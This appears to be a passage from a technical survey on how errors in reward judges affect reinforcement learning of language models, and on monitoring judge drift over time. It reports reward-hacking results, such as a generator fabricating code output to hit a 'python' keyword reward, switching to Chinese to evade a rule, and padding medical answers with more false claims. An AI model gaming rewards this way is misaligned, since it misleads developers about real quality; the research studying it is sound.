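| Random errors at rates of 20% or 50% | Slower learning, mostly with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula layout | Slower learning; the generator drops the layout |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Much slower learning; the generator finds a way round the rule |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy stalls below the level reached with a correct reward |
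| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses to nearly zero |

The two keywords had different effects because they appear in different kinds of answers. "Certainly" tends to open an ordinary worked solution. The generator got "python" into its answers by writing imitation code and then making up the output.

These results favour strict judges, because false acceptances did lasting damage while false rejections only delayed learning. But reducing false acceptances did not always help. In one test, the team halved the range of wrong answers that the reward accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The stricter reward made fewer errors at the start of training but produced a worse generator, probably because it pushed every answer in the same direction.

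False rejections can also harm open-ended work more than the word "delay" suggests. When the reward rejected English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese. Its accuracy recovered because the program checked only the number, but an English-speaking user would consider the change a serious loss. If a stricter judge wrongly rejects answers that use analogies, the generator will learn to avoid them, and its score from that judge will recover.

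Other experiments found lasting losses even in accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately made the reward reject 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accept 20% of wrong answers. Training with this reward lowered the generator's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. When the training updates were adjusted for the error rates, the average after training was 31.9%. The false acceptances may have caused much of the loss, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of false rejections. Gupta and Joshi report a cleaner test by Xu and colleagues, who corrected the false rejections of a real rule-based checker and raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

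The survey also includes Rad and colleagues' direct comparison of the two kinds of error. At $d = 0.3$, a generator trained on mostly false rejections scored 16.0 and one trained on mostly false acceptances scored 14.6. A generator trained without errors scored 20.8. False acceptances lowered the score more, but the difference between the two kinds of error was much smaller than the loss from either.

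Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that the arrangement of errors also matters. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs and inverted every reward in a random 20% of groups. Final scores fell by less than a point on average, though the interval allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. Inverting the rewards of individual outputs did more harm, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864 at a rate of only 10%. When a whole group is inverted, the model is trained in the wrong direction on that group, but the intact groups outweigh it. Inverting single rewards disrupts the ranking of outputs within many groups.

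When the judge falsely rejects every good output in a group, the group loses its training signal instead. If the judge rejects all the correct outputs in 10% of mixed groups and, independently, accepts all the wrong ones in 10%, then by the formula in the paper, 81% of mixed groups keep their signal, 1% have it reversed, and 18% end up with eight equal rewards. A judge that can't handle a certain type of prompt would give equal rewards within every group of that type, and the generator would learn nothing from those prompts.

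Plesner and colleagues also replaced the program tests with model judges. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the generator's score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct programs, but a larger share of the programs the smaller one accepted were wrong. This fits the view that false acceptances are the greater danger, although the team ran each judge only once. Gupta and Joshi count the paper among those advising developers to prioritize precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, but Plesner and colleagues say their results don't establish this as a general rule.

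Cai and colleagues add some support from real checkers. Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while model judges more often err by accepting wrong ones. All four generators had worse average results with a model judge than with the rule-based checker, and Llama-3.2-3B fell from its starting 12.6% to 8.7%. Letting a small model reconsider the rule-based checker's rejections lowered the average for three of the four generators, perhaps because the small model also accepted wrong answers.

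A stricter judge is usually worth some false rejections, unless it often rejects outputs for having a good feature. To check for this, people can review a sample of outputs that the new judge rejects and look for features that the wrongly rejected ones share. The sample has to come from the old generator or from early in training, because a generator that has learned to avoid a feature no longer produces examples of it. The team can then count how often the feature appears at later checkpoints. For example, the judge might often wrongly reject answers that use a worked example. If 30% of early answers used one and only 3% of late answers do, the reward has probably removed something good. For *CogEvol*, people would review the code pages that the gate set to zero.

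### Qualities the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers, because no rubric lists everything that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by comparing their medical generator, trained with the strong judge, against its starting model. The same three reference models judged both models' answers to 500 prompts, with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained generator on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

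The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities, and the team repeated the exercise on HealthBench prompts:

| Quality | Medical prompts: before training | Medical prompts: after | HealthBench: before training | HealthBench: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
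| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The content of the rubrics likely explains this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria the generator satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second, and its answers became much longer.

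Longer answers also contained more false claims. When the answer to a given prompt came to meet more of the criteria that call for including specific content, the number of false claims tended to rise, but the proportion of claims that were false did not. The generator apparently made more mistakes because it said more, not because each claim had become less reliable, though readers still have to deal with the extra mistakes.

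The evidence has two weaknesses. No people compared the answers, because the study's human experts had only checked verdicts on single criteria. For judging without a rubric, the team also instructed the judges to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which favours the starting model. Each of the three judge models separately preferred the starting model, and the team showed every pair in both orders, so neither one unusual judge nor the order of the answers explains the result. But other instructions might have produced a smaller gap.

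The decline was milder on HealthBench, where the judges without a rubric preferred the starting model on about 57% of the prompts with a clear result. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but those can't explain the milder decline in these ratings because the generator didn't train on them and the judges didn't see them. A likelier reason is that answers to HealthBench prompts grew only 1.7 times longer, compared with 2.8 times on the other medical prompts.

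Training with the more accurate judge did less harm. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. A developer who makes a judge stricter by applying the same criteria more accurately should therefore expect less harm. Requiring every answer to include more items is riskier because it strengthens the pressure toward long answers. Penalties for false or irrelevant content might counteract that pressure, but Mahmoud and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

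### Cautious, short or uniform outputs

A penalty for mistakes can make silence the safest choice. Suppose a correct claim earns $w$ points, a false one costs $c$, and the generator's claim is correct with probability $q$. Including the claim pays on average only if

$$q > \frac{c}{w + c}$$

When the reward and the penalty are equal, the generator gains from any claim that is more likely true than false. If the penalty is four times the reward, it gains only from claims that are at least 80% likely to be true. The stricter reward removes the claims between 50% and 80%, which include many false claims but even more true ones. Removing them may be worthwhile in medical advice but probably isn't in brainstorming.

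A hard failure gate works similarly. A page might be worth 60 points without an optional feature and 65 with it. If the feature has a 10% chance of breaking the page and triggering the gate, the expected score with it is $0.9 \times 65 = 58.5$, so the generator scores higher on average by leaving it out. A generator trained this way might build simpler code playgrounds. But since its code pages scored lower under the hardened scorer, caution could explain the gap only if the generator had learned it on other page types, such as games, and applied it to code, where it didn't raise the score. Counting the controls on both generators' code pages would be a quick test.

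A judge may also reject whatever it can't follow. Training then favors methods that are easy to check, even when a method that is harder to check would solve more problems. Scores from the same judge won't show this loss of accuracy, because that judge favors clearer answers. A test that checks only final answers can reveal it.

More cautious wording doesn't always make advice safer. In the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the share of safety-disclaimer criteria the generator satisfied rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, while its safety rating fell slightly. Length alone doesn't show whether quality fell, either. Those medical answers got longer as they got worse, whereas the stricter rubric at LinkedIn made job-search queries shorter and better.

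Loss of variety is harder to see because it may not change the mean score. Suppose one generator always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while another has an even chance on every problem. Both solve 50% on the first attempt. Given eight attempts per problem, the first still solves 50%, but the second solves 99.6%. Researchers call the share of problems solved within $k$ attempts pass@k.

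Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which training a model on its own wrong answers lowered its pass@k below the untrained model's for every $k$ greater than 1. In contrast, when Plesner and colleagues inverted the rewards in 40% of groups, first-attempt success fell from 0.814 to 0.756, but success within 16 attempts matched the baseline. That generator could still solve as many problems, but less reliably.

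Stories and web pages have no pass@k, but the team can generate eight outputs per prompt with each generator, using the same sampling settings, and ask people to count the different approaches. A lack of variety also weakens training, because similar outputs tend to get equal rewards.

### Telling the causes apart

The team can start by comparing the new training judge's scores for the new generator and the checkpoint it started from. False rejections, missing criteria and caution all harm the generator even as its reward rises. If the new generator scores higher, the reward had enough signal, and any harm is in something this judge undervalues. If the score barely rose, a weak signal is the more likely cause. In a mixed training set, progress on one type of prompt may also have made the generator worse at another, so the team should check each type separately.

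Further checks should give different results depending on the cause:

| Check | Weak signal | False rejections | Incomplete rubric | Excess caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference judge's scores by criterion | Little change | Fall where the training judge errs | Rise on the listed criteria | Fall on detail or ambition |
| People's choice between old and new outputs, without a rubric | Old ones, if the old reward taught more | Old ones with the rejected feature | Old ones that are shorter or more accurate | Old ones, mostly on hard prompts |
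| Length and variety | Little change | One feature disappears | Usually longer | Often shorter or more alike |
| Longer training | Often helps | The feature stays away | No help, and perhaps more harm | No help |
| A milder reward | Faster learning | The feature can return | Little help without new criteria | Bolder outputs return |

Real cases can combine several of these. A judge that rejects many good outputs also makes more groups uniform, for example.

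The human comparison doesn't need many outputs. If people prefer the old output in 60% of 200 pairs, the 95% interval is about 53% to 67%. A preference as strong as the 78.4% that Mahmoud and colleagues found with model judges would be clear from 50 pairs.

Tasks with objective answers can reveal damage outside the domain the team trained on. Gupta and Joshi cite a result from Cai and colleagues in which training with uncorrected reward errors lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%. Because the questions have fixed answers, a judge's taste can't explain that drop. A stable score is less informative, because a generator can keep its knowledge and still write worse stories.

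To test whether more training would close the gap, the team should extend the runs with both rewards, since extending only the stricter one gives that generator an unfair advantage. Even then, a weak signal may do lasting harm. The survey notes that when training penalizes KL divergence from the starting model, a generator trained on noisy rewards can settle at a lower accuracy than it would otherwise reach. If the gap stops shrinking, more training won't close it.

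The team can also take the generator trained on the stricter reward and continue training it on a milder one, such as a gate that deducts 20 points where the old gate gave zero. A reference judge or people should score the result, because a milder reward may also bring back the old inflation. If accurate scoring is available but expensive, the team can use it for some of the training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that a correct reward on every tenth step largely repaired training that had stalled. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" took a correct reward on every second step.

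## Keep scores comparable while judges and generators change

The checks so far compare one old judge with one new one, but a team that scores its generator for months has to keep verifying that the judge hasn't changed. A provider can update a hosted judge without notice, or remove a feature the team relied on. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a study of unstable graders, notes that its main remedy used the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is, and that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support it.

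Teams also tighten judges on purpose as the generator improves, and this can hide progress. Here is a constructed case in which the team writes a stricter rubric each time the mean score reaches 0.80:

| Stage | Rubric | Score at the start | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 2 | B | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 3 | C | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The final score is 0.80 in every stage, although the generator improved each time. The outputs scored at the end of stage 1 and the start of stage 2 are the same, so the fall from 0.80 to 0.66 comes entirely from the change in rubric. The team knows this only because it scored those outputs with both rubrics.

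Adding the three gains gives 0.43, but that total is rough. A point under rubric C may represent a larger or smaller improvement than a point under A, and errors accumulate. If each stage's gain has an independent standard error of 0.02, the sum over nine stages has a standard error of 0.06. It is safer to periodically score the first generator's saved outputs with the current rubric.

### A test that watches the judge

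*Who Drifted* considers a company that monitors a live product with a judge and sees the score fall. A cheap judge scores every output, and a stronger judge scores a random share of them (30% in the main set-up). A monitor combines the two sets of scores in much the same way as the corrected mean combines judge scores with human ratings. It raises an alarm when quality seems to have dropped on any criterion for any topic, but the same alarm would go off if the stronger judge had become harsher.

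The method therefore adds 200 anchors that people rated before monitoring began. After every fifth output, the current strong judge scores one anchor, drawn at random, and the software computes the gap

$$g = \frac{\text{judge's score} - \text{human rating} + 1}{2}$$

Scores and ratings run from 0 to 1, so $g$ does too, and 0.5 means the judge and human agree. The baseline, $g_0$, is the average gap when the original judge scores all 200 anchors. A judge that was always a little lenient does not trigger an alarm, because the test detects only departures from the baseline.

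The software then places a bet that the judge has become harsher. The stake starts at 1, and each anchor multiplies it by

$$1 + \lambda\,(g_0 - g)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier anchors only. If the judge hasn't changed, $g$ averages $g_0$, so the multiplier averages exactly 1 and no betting strategy makes the stake grow on average. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 then limits the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 100 to 1 in 100. The team can therefore look after every anchor without raising the false alarm rate. With five criteria and a bet in each direction (harsher and more lenient), there are ten stakes, and the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

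Suppose the baseline is 0.55 and a stricter prompt lowers every gap to 0.45. With $\lambda = 1$, the stake grows by 10% per anchor and passes 100 after 49 anchors, or 245 outputs. Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, which slows the growth.

Ordinary significance tests lose their protection when someone repeats them after every new score. A z-test on a rolling window, which *Who Drifted* calls the industry default, raised a false alarm on 75% of the simulated streams in which nothing changed. The betting test did so on 3%. (The 20-essay check described earlier avoids the problem in another way, since a team runs it once for each known change of version.)

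### Why the anchors have to react first

The anchors and their human ratings never change, and the calculation uses no data from the product, so only a change in the judge can shift the average gap. But a harsher judge also lowers the product's scores, so both alarms may go off after such a change.

The method handles this with a waiting window. If the anchor alarm goes off before the main alarm, or within a set number of outputs after it, the verdict is that the judge changed. If the window closes without an anchor alarm, the verdict is that the product got worse. A team with too few anchors will mistake a change in the judge for a decline in the product, because the window will close before the anchor alarm goes off.

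*Who Drifted* tested the method on scores for assistant answers and for summaries. Each condition had 60 simulated streams of 1,200 outputs, and the change came after the 300th output.

| Change | Correct verdicts, answers | Correct verdicts, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| More lenient judge model | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Strict judge prompt, window of 50 outputs | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Strict judge prompt, window of 300 outputs | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
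| Worse product, same judge | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

The paper's text gives the perfect result for summaries as 240 of 240, but its table lists 120 streams. The strict prompt lowered scores more on summaries than on answers, so the anchors showed the change sooner, after a median of 205 outputs compared with 370. In another test, which artificially lowered the judge's scores, 50 anchors at a rate of one per 20 outputs were too few. The method misattributed 48 of 60 judge changes on answers and 58 of 60 on summaries to the product.

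The 60 out of 60 result covers only one judge change, because all 60 streams replay saved scores from the same switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The new judge was also more lenient, and the main alarm reacts only to falling scores, so this switch was very unlikely to produce a false verdict that the product had got worse. The result does show that 200 anchors can detect a small shift, at most 0.072 on any criterion. The strict prompt is the real test of attribution. In half of those 120 streams the product had got worse too, but "the judge changed" still counts as the correct verdict under the method, so the team would have to check the product afterward.

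With a window of 50, monitoring cost about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score every output, and the anchors accounted for 0.20 of that. The window of 300 raised the relative cost on answers to between 0.68 and 0.71. A set-up with a relative cost of 0.21 missed most real declines in the product.

*Who Drifted* is a preprint by one author, and its evidence comes from sudden changes to judges from one company. It doesn't cover gradual drift or a live product. The test tracks an average, so it can miss changes that cancel out. For example, the newer Gemma judge was harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, which might have moved the average gap very little. A change confined to one topic is also harder to detect, because averaging dilutes it.

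A more serious limitation of fixed anchors is that they can't reveal when an unchanged judge has become less accurate on a retrained generator's outputs.

### How judges and anchors age

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this kind of ageing. They sorted generators into a weak, mostly older group and a stronger, newer group. The weak generators solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems on the first attempt, while the stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. For each group, they trained nine judges, using three base models and three training methods, on pairs of answers from that group, one right and one wrong.

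Judges seem to do best on the kind of output they trained on. All nine judges trained on weak generators' answers were less accurate on strong generators' answers, while eight of the nine trained on strong answers were more accurate on strong answers than on weak ones. The first result alone could mean that strong generators make subtler mistakes, but the second shows that strong answers weren't harder for every judge.

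Retraining judges on strong answers improved their accuracy on strong answers in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points. They lost little accuracy on weak answers, and some improved. Three judges trained first on weak answers and then on strong ones adapted more evenly to both. Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions they hadn't trained on, so new prompts, like new generators, can make a judge less accurate.

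The study measured whether fine-tuned judges pick the right answer from a pair, not what scores they give, and it used questions with known answers. We can't use it to estimate how many points a prompted judge's scores would drift on stories or web pages. But it supports the earlier advice to validate a judge again on the retrained generator's outputs.

Anchors age in a similar way. If they all come from an old generator, the judge may score them as before while its accuracy on current work declines. They may also be much worse than current outputs, so their scores won't reveal a shift in how the judge scores good work. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, found a related problem in pairwise comparisons, where all the other models are compared against one anchor model. The best and worst models made poor anchors because they won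 or lost nearly every comparison, which gave little information about how the other models compare.

The human ratings can go out of date too. If people now expect a medical answer to mention a new guideline, an answer once rated 5 may now deserve a 3. An accurate judge that applies the new expectation would then set off the anchor alarm.

One remedy is to keep collecting human ratings. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix monitors judges of short texts that explain why it recommends a title. Netflix began with about 900 human-rated explanations and added roughly 300 a week during its online tests. When agreement between the judge and people falls too far, the system revises the judge's rubric, and a person reviews the revision. Fresh ratings show whether the judge is accurate on current work,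 but a team also needs fixed anchors, because the agreement figure can change when the rated examples change, even if the judge stays the same.

### Rubrics that change during training

Some systems rewrite the rubric while the generator trains. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write video scripts. Whenever all eight scripts in a group got full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 could write a replacement criterion. In the best version of the method, the replacement usually targeted a flaw GPT-5.4 had identified in some of the scripts. The training judge then scored the same eight scripts on the new criterion before the generator learned from them.

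Scripts that had full marks on the old criteria scored an average of 0.82 on the replacements. If the replaced criteria carried a third of the weight, the reward would fall by 0.06 even though the scripts hadn't changed. This drop doesn't harm GRPO, which compares scripts only within a group, and in 78% of cases the new criteria separated scripts that had tied. But a chart of the mean reward over training combines the effects of the generator's progress and the changes to the criteria.

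To get around this, Tian and colleagues generated new scripts at two points in training and scored each set on both the replaced and the new criteria:

| | Halfway | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced criteria | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| New criteria | 0.906 | 0.931 |

Scores rose on both rubrics, so the improvement doesn't depend on which one is used. But scores on the replaced criteria fell below the perfect score they had before replacement. Some of that fall is expected, because the system replaces a criterion when all eight scripts happen to satisfy it, and new scripts won't always do so.

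They also scored the final generators on twelve fixed criteria not used in training. Over four seeds, the generator trained with changing rubrics averaged 75.8 out of 100, against 72.0 for one trained with fixed rubrics. GPT-5.4 did this scoring and had also written the new criteria in the changing rubrics, so it may favour the qualities those criteria rewarded. Human raters, however, preferred the changing-rubric generator's script in 38 of 60 blind pairs and the other generator's in 13, and were undecided on nine.

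For a variant with one shared rubric per type of video, the team isolated the effect of a single rubric revision. It copied a checkpoint and trained one copy with the old rubric and the other with the revised one, keeping the data order and random state the same. After 20 steps, training with the revised rubric scored 0.79 points higher on average across three types of video. The lead is small and comes from one pair of runs per type, but this design needs little training to test a rubric change before committing to it.

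### What to record and when to act

When a rubric changes during training, the final version isn't enough to reproduce the run. *MetaRubric* (2026) retrained generators with only the final version and recovered 5.0% of the original gain in one comparison and 20.7% in another. A team should save every revision with the training step at which it took effect. It should also save the outputs and the score on each criterion, because the total alone isn't enough to recompute a score under a new rubric. For the anchors, it should log every score with its date, and the disagreement between repeated scorings.

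| What happens | What to do |
|---|---|
| The anchor alarm goes off, or the provider announces a new version | Rescore all anchors and a sample of recent outputs; compare old and new judges on both generators if the old judge still runs |
| The team revises the rubric | Score the same outputs with both versions before training continues |
| A new generator arrives, or outputs change noticeably in style | Have people rate a sample, and add some of it to the anchors |
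| Most anchors are now clearly worse than current outputs | Replace some of them with recent outputs of varied quality |
| People's expectations change | Have people rate the anchors again |

Before fitting a new conversion, the team should run the two anchor checks described earlier, which take about 200 judge calls according to *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. Their results hold only for the task and prompt tested. The Mistral judge that gave 93% of research proposals the same score could still distinguish good from bad in code reviews, and rewording its prompt restored part of the spread in proposal scores. Small movements that don't set off the alarm don't justify another conversion, since every conversion adds its own error.

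When anchors need replacing, the team should replace perhaps 50 of the 200 at a time and have the same judge score the old and new ones in the same week. The remaining 150 connect the new scores to the old. The team also has to compute a new baseline and restart the stakes at 1, or the betting test may signal a change in the judge when only the anchors have changed.
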